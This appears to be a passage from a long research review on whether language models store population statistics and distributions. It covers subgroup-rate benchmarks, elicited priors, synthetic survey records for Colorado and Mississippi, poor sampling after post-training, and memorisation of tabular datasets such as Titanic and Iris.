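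An overall rate, such as the share of American adults with diabetes, is a typical landmark figure. Answering every question with the topic's overall rate, and ignoring everything else in the question, would have matched or beaten every model the researchers tested. This rule has an advantage because it uses the exact rate from the survey that supplies the correct answers, while a model may have learned a slightly different rate from another survey. Even so, the models either misremembered many overall rates or remembered them and adjusted them badly for the groups, and the published averages don't show which.

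The paper's abstract states that language models "do not contain knowledge on observational distributions", where "observational" means how things are in a population as opposed to how they would change after an intervention. The results section makes a weaker claim, that the models have some access to such knowledge, since their scores are above zero. The weaker claim is better supported, because models with no knowledge of American populations couldn't have averaged 41 against baselines this strict. But the models still fell well short of usable knowledge about subgroups, and the direct method rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for a low score.

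### Web search, extra training and memorised questions

Plečko's team gave GPT-4.1 web access on 11 tasks where it had scored zero without it, and it scored zero on all 11 again. Eight of the tasks concerned marijuana use, two health insurance and one cigarettes. Web access should have helped if the model had failed because it lacked the figures. Scores can't go below zero, so they can hide some improvement. An error that shrank from 20 points to 12 would still score zero if the baseline's error was 10. But a model that had found the right table and read it correctly should have beaten the baseline on at least some tasks, so GPT-4.1 probably didn't find the tables or didn't use them well.

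The researchers also tried to teach a distribution by example. They drew 2,500 people from the drug-use survey and 2,500 from BRFSS, and had a Gemma model write a short story about each person that mentioned their age, sex, education and answers. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on the stories. Llama improved on 6 of the 10 drug-use tasks that asked directly about one attribute, and Mistral improved on 3. On the 33 drug-use tasks with several attributes, both models scored zero before and after training. The BRFSS results were mixed, and some scores fell sharply.

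This is weak evidence about what models can learn, because 2,500 stories contain little information about small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population would appear in about 25 stories, and if its true rate were 15%, an estimate from 25 people would have a standard error of seven percentage points. The researchers chose not to train the models on summary statistics, which they regard as factual rather than probabilistic knowledge. But models probably learn much of what they know about populations from published summaries, and a model that had learned those summaries would do well on the benchmark.

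The results by dataset suggest that summaries matter. Models did best on FBI arrest statistics, the American Community Survey, college degrees by sex, and occupations by sex and race. For three of these four, the agencies' websites include the exact tables behind the questions. Models that remembered landmark figures would produce this pattern.

Plečko's team nevertheless concluded that memorisation may not play an important role. They measured how predictable the text of each question was to two models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4. If a model had seen a question and its answer in training, the question should be unusually predictable and the score unusually high. They found no such relationship between predictability and score. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the questions, but they could still have memorised the figures. The team had written the questions themselves, and a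 model can memorise the share of women among librarians from a government table without having seen the question about it.

Asking models what they remember doesn't settle whether they store these distributions. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers asked three models for the published answer distributions of the 2022 General Social Survey, also one of the ten datasets in Plečko's benchmark. They asked ten times for each item and told the models to answer only if they recalled the figures. All three models said in every run that they did not. But a model's report on its own memory is unreliable, and a model could store an approximate rate without recalling a publication that contains it.

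### Averages that are unlikely to be in print

Renda and colleagues tried to rule out verbatim recall by choosing quantities that were probably unpublished. They took health data from NHANES, job data from the recruitment site Glassdoor and company data from PitchBook, a database of private investments. A program picked up to three conditions at random and calculated a statistic for the people, jobs or companies that met them. A typical statistic is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some threshold. Of the 178 statistics, 19 describe a whole dataset and 159 describe a filtered group.

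A model had to answer with a prior, a probability distribution expressing its belief about the true value of the statistic. It chose a normal, log-normal or beta distribution (beta suits percentages) and supplied the parameters. The researchers compared the prior's mean with the true value, then divided the model's average error by that of an estimate from five random members of the same group. A ratio below 1 means the model had the smaller average error.

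They also scored the whole prior, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F is the prior's cumulative distribution function and y is the true value, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 for values of x at or above the truth and 0 below it. If the model gives one number with complete certainty, this equals the ordinary absolute error. A prior that is in the right place but too vague gets a worse score, and so does one that is confident and wrong. The CRPS ratio again compares the model with five samples. For o4-mini it was 1.01 on PitchBook, 1.17 on NHANES and 2.42 on Glassdoor. For GPT-4o it was 1.10, 1.86 and 3.31.

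The abstract describes the priors as worth "about five samples from the underlying data distribution". The win rates for o4-mini are more detailed, showing for each sample size how often the mean of its prior was closer to the truth than an estimate from the sample.

| Sample size | NHANES | PitchBook | Glassdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.3% | 50.8% | 37.0% |
| 10 | 59.5% | 50.8% | 21.7% |
| 20 | 47.3% | 49.2% | 13.0% |
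| 30 | 37.8% | 50.8% | 8.7% |

On NHANES, o4-mini's estimates were usually better than those from a sample of five people, but their average CRPS was worse, so they must have been close most of the time and occasionally badly wrong. The PitchBook result is odder because the sample size made almost no difference to how often o4-mini did better, so about half of its estimates beat a sample of 30 companies and most of the others were worse than even a sample of five.

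How close the average of five people comes to the true mean depends on how much the quantity varies. For roughly normal data, the average of n people is typically off by about 0.8 × SD / √n, which is 0.36 SDs for five people and 0.15 SDs for thirty. On this scale, three quarters of o4-mini's estimates in the NHANES column are within 0.36 SDs of the true value, and about half are within 0.2. For the Fitbit heart rates described earlier, which have an SD of 7.7, 0.2 SDs is about 1.5 beats per minute. If a model had the right spread and shape but its centre was off by 0.2 SDs, its percentiles would be wrong by up to eight points. That is a decent approximation, and many people could not do as well.

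It is less clear that o4-mini knew much about the filtered groups. The program kept a condition if it moved the average by at least 5%. Suppose adults weigh 80 kg on average with an SD of 20 kg, and those with some condition average 84 kg. The average of five people with the condition would typically be about 7 kg off. A model that ignored the condition and gave the average for all adults would be only 4 kg off, so it would beat the five-person average. It would lose to the average of thirty people, which is typically about 3 kg off. A model can therefore beat five people by knowing only the average for all adults, so the 37.8% win rate against thirty is better evidence of knowledge about the group itself.

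The priors contained useful information. When the researchers combined o4-mini's prior with five samples, the result beat the five samples alone about 70% of the time in all three domains. With thirty people from NHANES, the combination won only 50.4% of the time, so the advantage had disappeared. Changing the system prompt, the reasoning effort or how the prior was stated made little difference, so the limit seems to be the information in the models rather than how the researchers asked for it. This differs from the result on Plečko's benchmark, but in Renda's study every prompt was about the population from the start.

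### Uncertainty about a mean and spread in a population

The SD of a prior in OpenEstimate measures how unsure the model is about one number, not how much a population varies. For example, the researchers' prompt includes a normal prior for the average height of men in some country, with a mean of 175 cm and an SD of 2.5 cm. This sensibly implies that the average is probably between 170 and 180 cm. If the same distribution described individual men, only about one in 1,500 would be taller than 183 cm, which is far too few.

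More data reduce the uncertainty about an average but not the variation between individuals. Across 92,457 Fitbit users, heart rate has a standard deviation of 7.7 beats per minute, but the standard error of the mean is only 7.7 / √92,457, or about 0.03. OpenEstimate therefore tests only whether models can recall the centre of a distribution. This is enough for yes-or-no outcomes, since the rate determines the whole distribution, but for a quantity such as weight it leaves out the spread and the shape.

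In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, each with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The models were far too confident about the figures they gave. Again, this is a separate error from underestimating how much populations vary, and isn't evidence of it.

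### Newer models

No one appears to have published scores for late-2026 models on either benchmark. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from the spring of 2025, and better models have replaced both. Hobor and colleagues provide the most useful update, since two of their four datasets, NHANES and Glassdoor, also appear in OpenEstimate. They likewise ask about figures that don't appear word for word in published sources, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness.

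GPT-4.1 had a median error of 38.7% of the true value. Gemini 3 Pro's was 20.9% when it used its highest reasoning effort and answered every question, and Claude Opus 4.5's was about 23%. GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4.1 at high effort (37.3%) and much worse at low effort (70.6%). More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy across the models. We would expect this if the difficulty lies in recalling a figure, since a model can't work out how many Americans have high blood pressure by thinking for longer.

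Web search helped as little here as it did in Plečko's benchmark. In a small trial with four models, answers with search beat answers without it only 39.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's median error rose by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The models may have found figures for a neighbouring population or year and used them instead of their own better estimates.

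Among questions about percentages, the models did worst on NHANES. They beat a constant answer of 50% on only 60.9% of the NHANES items, compared with 88.9% of the personality items. They beat it 97.5% of the time when the true NHANES figure was below 20%, but any answer under 50% would do so. When the true figure was above 50%, they beat it 57.8% of the time. Their median answer on NHANES was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. The models seem to be matching a surface pattern, that health conditions are uncommon, which is right for most diseases but wrong for things like having ever smoked 100 cigarettes. In OpenEstimate the models tended to overestimate instead, so there is no single bias to correct.

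### Colorado and Mississippi

Another test is to have a model write out the population person by person. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate survey records for 6,220 adults in Colorado and 3,044 in Mississippi. The researchers gave the models 14 BRFSS questions with their answer codes, but no figures, and told them to use whatever they knew about the survey. Each request produced 75 records.

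The researchers compared each variable's distribution with the real survey's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Small values can reflect large differences. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence is only about 0.009 between 50% and 61% answering yes, and 0.129 between 50% and 88%.

| Variable | Colorado, Gemini | Colorado, GPT | Mississippi, Gemini | Mississippi, GPT | Mean |
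|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Exercise | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Age | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Body mass index | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| General health | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| Education | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
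| Depression | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Race | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Smoking | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.093 | 0.043 |
| Income | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.102 | 0.045 |
| Heart disease | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| Diabetes | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| Insurance | 0.130 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.129 |

Gemini and GPT-4.1 both reproduced the main contrasts between Colorado and Mississippi. The Coloradans they generated were healthier than the Mississippians, as in reality, though both models exaggerated how healthy Colorado is. The models must therefore contain some information about each state, and weren't just generating average Americans for both.

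Health insurance was the least accurate variable in both states. Gemini generated too many people with insurance through an employer. GPT-4.1 generated too many on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and none without insurance. Ignorance is unlikely to explain that omission, since it is common knowledge that some Americans are uninsured. The cause may be the way the model generates records, which tends to leave out less common answers. If so, the table understates what the models have stored. Alternatively, the models may have stored the types of insurance but not their proportions. GPT-4.1 also scored zero on insurance in Plečko's benchmark, which did not require it to generate records, so a lack of knowledge probably accounts for part of the error.

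The results for income and body mass index come closest to testing a whole distribution, because both are continuous quantities divided into ordered brackets. The results for body mass index were fairly good everywhere. For income, GPT-4.1's divergence was 0.014 in Colorado and 0.102 in Mississippi. A model with a stored distribution of American incomes that it could shift to suit each state would probably not do so well in Colorado and so badly in Mississippi.

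### Averages, whole distributions and subgroups

Models seem to recall overall averages and rates most accurately, although the two main benchmarks give only indirect support for this. All of Plečko's tasks concern subgroups. Scores were lower for tasks with several attributes than for those with one, but the two sets use different datasets and outcomes. Among the tasks with several attributes, scores did not clearly fall as the number of attributes rose. OpenEstimate includes 19 whole-dataset statistics but doesn't report their errors separately.

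In a November 2026 study that makes the comparison more directly, Wu and Xiao tested Jev, a model that TypeSafe sells for making numerical predictions, on American opinion surveys. Their prompts avoid the weakness of the token method by specifying that the respondent is drawn at random from the survey's population. For six questions about the population as a whole, the model's errors ranged from 1.9 to 23.5 points. In one of its best answers, it estimated that 61.3% of respondents thought men and women were similar in workplace abilities, and the real figure was 63.3%. When told that the respondent was a woman who described herself as having traditional values, the model lowered its estimate to 19.7%, but the real figure for such women was 62.4%. For men with traditional values, it predicted 16%, and the real figure was 56%. Both estimates followed a stereotype that the survey data do not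 support.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, found something similar in a larger comparison of models with the World Values Survey. They divided respondents into several hundred groups by country, age, education and other attributes, and asked models to answer as a member of each. Their accuracy score, which is 1 for a perfect match with every group's answers, had a median of about 0.83. A separate score measures whether the groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model's answers, and its median was about 0.06. Most of the 164 results come from fairly small open models, some with extra training, and only four from a recent commercial model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The survey's own sampling noise would also pull the second score down. Still, 0.06 is close to what random differences between groups would produce. These are opinions, on which stereotypes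 may mislead a model more than they do on incomes or heart rates.

Models reproduce some relationships between subgroups well. Anderson and colleagues reweighted their generated people to match the mix of age, sex, race, income and education in each small census area, then estimated the share of adults in fair or poor health. In Colorado, the estimates had a correlation with official figures of 0.74 for Gemini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.83 for estimates based on the real survey. In Mississippi, both models did slightly better than the real survey. The Census Bureau supplied the make-up of each area, so the models contributed only the link between demographics and poor health, which was nearly right. For insurance coverage, however, the correlations ranged from only −0.08 to 0.26.

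Evidence is scarcest for whole distributions. A model can get the average income of a group right and still be wrong about how many people in it earn three times that average. Brackets for income and body mass index test this only coarsely, and in only two states. A more direct test is to have models describe the full range of a quantity, or to draw many values from them and examine the spread.

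## Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Researchers often ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat the answers as a sample from a distribution stored in its weights. If the weights store the distribution of adult heights, repeated requests for the height of a random adult should produce a realistic spread. This assumes the model can also sample from a distribution it stores, which is a separate ability.

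A model's output is random only where a token is sampled from its predictive distribution. To answer "heads" in 70% of calls, the model must give "heads" a probability of 0.7, rather than putting nearly all its probability on the likelier answer, as it might with the question about marijuana use. It can't adjust later answers to correct the overall proportion, because each call has no record of the earlier ones. Heights and incomes are harder to sample because the right spread often depends on the probabilities of several tokens in a row.

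The usual measure of how far the answers fall from a target is total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares and halves the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all outcomes x

This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. If the target is 70% heads and 30% tails but the model always answers "heads", the distance is ½ × (|0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0|) = 0.30, so 30% of the answers would have to change to match the target. (The TEXT2DISTBENCH score described earlier is 1 minus this distance.) Always giving the most common outcome produces a small distance when that outcome is very common. The distance is 0.05 for a 95/5 split, but 0.80 for five equally likely options.

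### Targets stated in the prompt

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared how well a model describes a distribution with how well it samples from one. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, five target distributions. To test sampling, they asked for one outcome per call and made 200 calls for each target. To test describing, they asked for a single response containing either a list of 20 outcomes or the probabilities. The table gives the distance between GPT-4o's results and each target.

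| Target | One outcome per call | List of 20 outcomes | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal options | 0.743 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 70/30 choice | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Two peaks (40/10/0/10/40) | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Skewed (50/20/10/10/10) | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

For the 70/30, two-peaked and skewed targets, the sampling distances equal those of a model that always gives one of the most common options.

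GPT-4o's good scores for describing the target distribution are not evidence of stored knowledge, because the prompt contained that distribution and the model only had to copy it. The researchers scored the stated probabilities by drawing 200 values from them with ordinary software, so even a perfect copy would be about 0.04 from the target on average, by chance. The comparison does show that a model can have complete and correct information about a distribution and still draw from it very badly.

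The problem is in the model's probabilities. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. GPT-4o's difference was 14.75, which makes one option about 2.5 million times as likely as the other. Across four targets, the gap between the top two options ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. Users can flatten the probabilities by raising the temperature, a setting that divides every logit by the same number, but shrinking 14.75 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Stating the target made the problem worse, since the gap between the same two options was only 6.50 without it.

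Changes to the prompt helped little. Jang and colleagues tried seven, such as naming the bias or adding 20 example outcomes, and the best still left a mean distance of 0.43. One prompt told GPT-4o to divide the range from 0 to 1 among the options according to their probabilities, pick a random number in that range, and report the option it landed on. This procedure works if the numbers are random, but for the 70/30 target, GPT-4o's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65. Since every number below 0.70 leads to the first option, the distance was again 0.30.

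### Post-training and the collapse to one answer

Jang and colleagues found evidence that sampling gets much worse during post-training, the training that turns a language model into an assistant. They tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage. The mean distance of its samples from the five targets rose from 0.236 before post-training to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

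Any additional training might have had this effect, so the researchers also compared two models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5, whose distance was 0.203. One was trained further on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and code, without instructions, and its distance was slightly better, at 0.168. The other was trained to follow instructions, and its distance was 0.540.

The prompts differed too. The base models saw three solved examples, and the instruction-following models did not. To remove this difference, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added the weight changes from instruction training to the Qwen2.5 base model a quarter at a time. The distance rose at every step, from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them. The base models weren't good samplers either, with distances around 0.2.

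Gu, De and colleagues (2026) saw a similar contrast in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* when they asked models for a random digit. Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit and 31% on another, while its base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%. *UnpredictaBench*, a set of 448 sampling tasks by Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), gives less clear evidence. They write that instruction tuning slightly improved their main score, but their results imply that the tuned Qwen3.5-2B passed 13.3% of tasks, and they report 16.6% for its base model.

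Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 questions about economic opinions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The models answered as individual respondents, and separately estimated what share of people chose each answer. For the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, the post-trained model's simulated answers were further from the survey results than the base model's (a distance of 0.427 against 0.274), but its stated shares were closer (0.185 against 0.223). If simulated answers measured what a model has stored, post-training would have had to destroy knowledge and add to it at the same time. In the smallest pair, however, the stated shares got slightly worse after post-training.

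### Survey results that the prompt leaves out

Jang and colleagues also ran a test in which the prompt did not contain the answer, using 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. To sample, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, given each person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. The mean distance between the pooled answers and Pew's results was 0.46. To describe the distribution, GPT-4o estimated in a single call the share of the population choosing each answer, and the mean distance was 0.22.

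The simulated people gave very uniform answers. When the researchers ran each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times, 57 produced the same answer every time. Real people who share those six attributes disagree with each other, and pooling can't recover that disagreement if the model gives each type of person a single opinion. The choice of people doesn't explain the result, since the distance was 0.48 when the descriptions came from the actual respondents to each question.

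GPT-4o's descriptions therefore showed more knowledge of American opinion than its simulated respondents did, though perhaps not much more. On the questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, giving every option an equal share produces a distance of 0.271. If the five-point questions are similar, the descriptions' distance of 0.22 is only modestly better than an uninformed guess, while the simulated respondents did considerably worse than one. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a distance of 0.142 on the 59 questions.

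Pew publishes its results, so a model could also have memorised some of them. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by using 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all 16 of the models it tests had finished training. It measures a model's accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. On the new polls, the models were as accurate as samples of between 7 and 49 people. For a question that splits 60/40, this corresponds to a typical error of about 19 percentage points for the weakest model and 7 for the strongest.

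On 961 older survey questions, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were about as accurate as a random sample of 23 people, and GPT-6 Astra's were about as accurate as a sample of 21. Assigning equal shares to every option matched a sample of only 4. On the 21 questions from the General Social Survey, which researchers cite very widely, Claude Fable 5.2 matched a sample of 345. That corresponds to an error of less than three percentage points on a question that splits 60/40, which suggests that the model had memorized the published figures.

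The models could not have stored the results of polls that hadn't happened yet. They must have estimated them from more general information, perhaps including earlier polls on similar subjects and the usual differences between Democrats and Republicans. They did more than repeat landmark figures, but they didn't retrieve a stored distribution. The same is largely true of the models that predicted reactions to unseen films in TEXT2DISTBENCH.

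### Poor sampling and mathematical understanding

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the parameters of 15 distributions and asked for 1,000 values from each distribution. When each value came from a separate call, ten of the models failed the study's statistical test on every distribution, and the eleventh passed on one. When a model wrote all 1,000 values in one response, and so could take its earlier values into account, the median model passed on one distribution and the best passed on six.

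With 1,000 values, a statistical test can reject a fairly good sampler, but most of these models were not close to the target distribution. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the values would have to move, on average, to match a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. A model that wrote 0 every time would score 0.80. When each value was requested in a separate call, the median model scored 0.55 and two models scored worse than 0.80.

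They conclude that language models imitate familiar distributions "without acquiring the underlying mathematical structure". *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model that needs an outside program to draw a random number "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability".

The experiments by Gu and colleagues are strong evidence against this inference. The models they tested also failed when each value came from a separate call. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose among four servers with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, it chose one of them 70% of the time and two of them almost never. But when the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, the larger models could convert it into a correct draw. To do this, a model treats the random number as a share of the population and finds the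 matching quantile, as in the earlier calculation of the 90th percentile for daily steps. Given the number 0.025 and a normal distribution with a mean of −23 and an SD of 1, Qwen3-32B found that z is about −1.96 and answered −24.96.

Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters passed the test for the normal distribution when they worked this way, and smaller ones failed. The larger models must have had a usable approximation to the normal curve, but they lacked a source of randomness.

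*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) found a related gap between judging simulated coin flips and producing them. A program generated sets of 100 flips, recorded as 0s and 1s, for 11 different probabilities of a 1. Llama 3.1 70B then judged whether each set fitted each probability, and was good at rejecting mismatches. Flips that the model produced itself often failed this check. They contained too many 1s, perhaps because the prompt mentioned only the probability of a 1. A prompt that gave the probabilities of both 0 and 1 cut the average error from about 25 percentage points to 12. Recognising the right probability takes little more than counting, so this is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the conversions. But the change of prompt does show how much samples can depend on wording that leaves the distribution unchanged.

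A small amount of training can also improve sampling. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters for about an hour on one graphics processor, rewarding outcomes that it produced too rarely and penalising those it produced too often. Its error fell by 36% on five families of distributions it had not been trained on. The model probably didn't learn much new mathematics in an hour, so at least some of the original error must have come from a tendency to favour certain outcomes rather than a lack of mathematical knowledge.

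Before this training, the model's descriptions were often poor too. It could usually name the family and parameters correctly, but when it wrote out the probability of each outcome, the median distance from the target was 0.71, as bad as for its samples. A model this small does seem to lack the necessary mathematics. Larger models may also lack it for less familiar distributions. The large errors on skewed families in the 2024 percentile study are much better evidence of this than bad samples are, because the models only had to state a percentile.

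A model that is weak at mathematics could still have stored the distribution of a real-world quantity, because it could remember enough percentiles to describe the distribution without a formula.

### Which answers count as evidence

A model's samples of a real quantity can be badly misleading about what information the model has. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write descriptions of people for an image generator, with heights that followed a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and an SD of 10 cm. The heights in the models' descriptions had SDs between 0.9 and 5.6 cm. A researcher who saw only those heights might conclude that the models had no information about how much people's heights vary, although the prompt included the correct SD.

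A narrow or distorted set of repeated answers is therefore not good evidence that a model lacks a stored distribution, and neither is a low score under the token method. Success would be more informative, because if separate calls reproduced the real spread of a quantity, including its tails, with no parameters in the prompt, the information would almost certainly have come from the weights.

Anderson and colleagues asked for many values in one response for Colorado and Mississippi. This approach avoids part of the problem because the model can balance new values against earlier ones, but it may still leave out less common cases.

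Of a model's answers, stated shares, percentiles and quantiles are the best evidence of what distribution it has stored, provided that the question names a real population and the prompt doesn't supply the distribution. But they can understate what the model has stored. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described human behaviour more accurately than they simulated it, but models with extra training on behavioural data tended to be better at simulating it. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating and last at describing.

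The figures a model states also need to agree with each other. Wu and Xiao had the commercial model Jev predict people's answers to two survey questions, using the first predicted answer to help predict the second. In both cases they tested, reversing the order of the questions changed how often each combination of answers occurred. No single stored distribution could have produced both sets of results. Percentiles are easy to check this way, since they should rise with the value and match the corresponding quantiles.

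A researcher can still get a sample by supplying the randomness, as Gu and colleagues did, instead of relying on the model to choose at random. For example, the researcher could use a program to generate a random number, such as 0.372, and then ask the model for the daily step count that 37.2% of American adults do not exceed. Repeating this with new random numbers would produce a sample from whatever distribution the model uses.

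## Memorised tables and habits with numbers

If a model correctly gives the 37.2nd percentile of adult step counts, the number must come from its weights, but the weights may store it only as text. Statistical tables, textbooks and data files circulate in thousands of identical copies, and a model that has memorised one can reproduce its figures without storing anything like the quantity's distribution. A model can also favour certain numbers, which distorts its answers regardless of what it has stored.

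### Datasets that GPT-4 could recite

Two 2024 papers, both titled *Elephants Never Forget*, provide the clearest evidence of memorised data. In the first, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) distinguish learning from memorisation. A model has learned from a dataset if it can do tasks that depend on the distribution behind the data. It has memorised the dataset if it can reproduce details of particular rows that nobody could work out from that distribution. The follow-up, by Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), adds newer datasets and more models.

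Both papers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tables stored as CSV files, which are plain text with one row per line. They used four tests of memorisation:

- **Header test.** The prompt contains the start of the file, cut off partway through an early row. The model passes if it finishes that row and writes at least the next one exactly.
- **Row completion.** The prompt contains consecutive rows from a random place in the file, and the model has to write the row that follows.
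- **Feature completion.** The prompt contains one row without a value that is almost unique, such as a passenger's name or a measurement with many decimal places. The model has to supply it.
- **First token.** The prompts are the same as for row completion, but only the first token of the next row counts. The researchers compare the model's accuracy with that of simple statistical predictors.

The prompts also included solved examples from other datasets, which showed the model the task without revealing any answers. Passing is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model can't deduce a stranger's name or a random measurement. Failing is weaker evidence against it, since the model may have memorised rows that these prompts don't get it to reproduce.

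| Dataset | Rows completed, GPT-3.5 | Rows completed, GPT-4 | Near-unique values, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris flowers | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | not tested |
| Wine | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 |
| OpenML Diabetes | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult Income | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California Housing | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
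| ACS Income (2022 data) | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

GPT-4 could write out the whole Iris file of 150 flowers from its first couple of rows. Both models also passed the header test on Adult Income and California Housing, but couldn't complete a single row from the middle of either file. Bordt and colleagues suggest that this is because data analysts often print the first few rows of a table in notebooks shared online. Most of the open models in the follow-up, including Llama 3.1 405B, also showed clear memorisation only of opening rows, except on Iris.

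Memorised rows made the models look better at prediction than they were. GPT-4 was shown 20 rows of Titanic passenger data with the outcomes included, then asked to predict whether another passenger survived. It was right 96% of the time with the original data. When the researchers altered the numbers by about 1% and replaced the names, its accuracy fell to 82%, close to the 79% of an ordinary statistical model. Altering digits, renaming columns, recoding categories and rounding values reduced GPT-4's accuracy by about six points on average across the five memorised datasets in this experiment. The same changes made no significant difference on datasets that the models had not seen.

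Financial data showed a similar contrast. When GPT-4 predicted the NASDAQ index from the previous 20 days' values, its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% for 2022, which it didn't cover. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022.

These results come from old models and unusually popular datasets, so we can't use them to estimate how many population tables a current model has memorised. But Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on the General Social Survey suggests that newer models still memorise famous statistics.

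### Relations between columns without the rows

A model can learn from a dataset without being able to recite it. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the name of the California Housing dataset and its column names, and asked for 1,000 rows. Only 0.1% of the rows it wrote were copies, but the correlations between columns closely matched those in the original. The model had apparently learned how location, house prices and incomes are related in California.

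GPT-3.5 still relied on memorised numbers to some extent. In the rows it generated, 99.53% of the values also occur in the dataset. One of the ten columns is median income, which has up to four decimal places, as in 3.4839. Even if all the values that don't occur in the dataset were in that column, more than 95% of the generated incomes would match an income in the dataset. GPT-3.5 seems to have combined memorised values into new and plausible rows.

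A correct correlation is also weak evidence that a model has the shape of each distribution right. If a model halved every income's distance from the average, the correlation between income and house prices would not change. Bordt and colleagues report that the models often give the correct most common value in each column but "rarely provide a good model of the finer details". The models had therefore learned something about the joint distribution but lacked much of the detail needed to answer a question about percentiles.

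On OpenML Diabetes, by contrast, more than half of the rows each model generated were copies. A model that copied enough random rows from a memorised table would produce the right mean, spread and even tails. Researchers therefore need to check for copies before attributing realistic samples to a stored distribution.

The follow-up also found evidence of more general knowledge. On ACS Income, which the models had not memorised, GPT-4 predicted with 77% accuracy whether someone earned more than $50,000. Its accuracy dropped to 57% when the researchers removed the column names and rescaled the numbers. The 20 examples it was given were not enough on their own, so GPT-4 must have used what it knew about how age, education and working hours relate to income.

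A model with billions of parameters could easily store percentile tables for thousands of quantities. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a table of 99 percentiles, each with three significant figures, would need about 990 bits, or fewer than 300 parameters.

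A language model cannot store all of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold only about 3.6 gigabytes. In their experiments, models memorised individual texts until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn reusable patterns instead. Exact memory should therefore be most common for text that recurs often, such as a famous dataset or a headline statistic.

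### Models trained on known distributions

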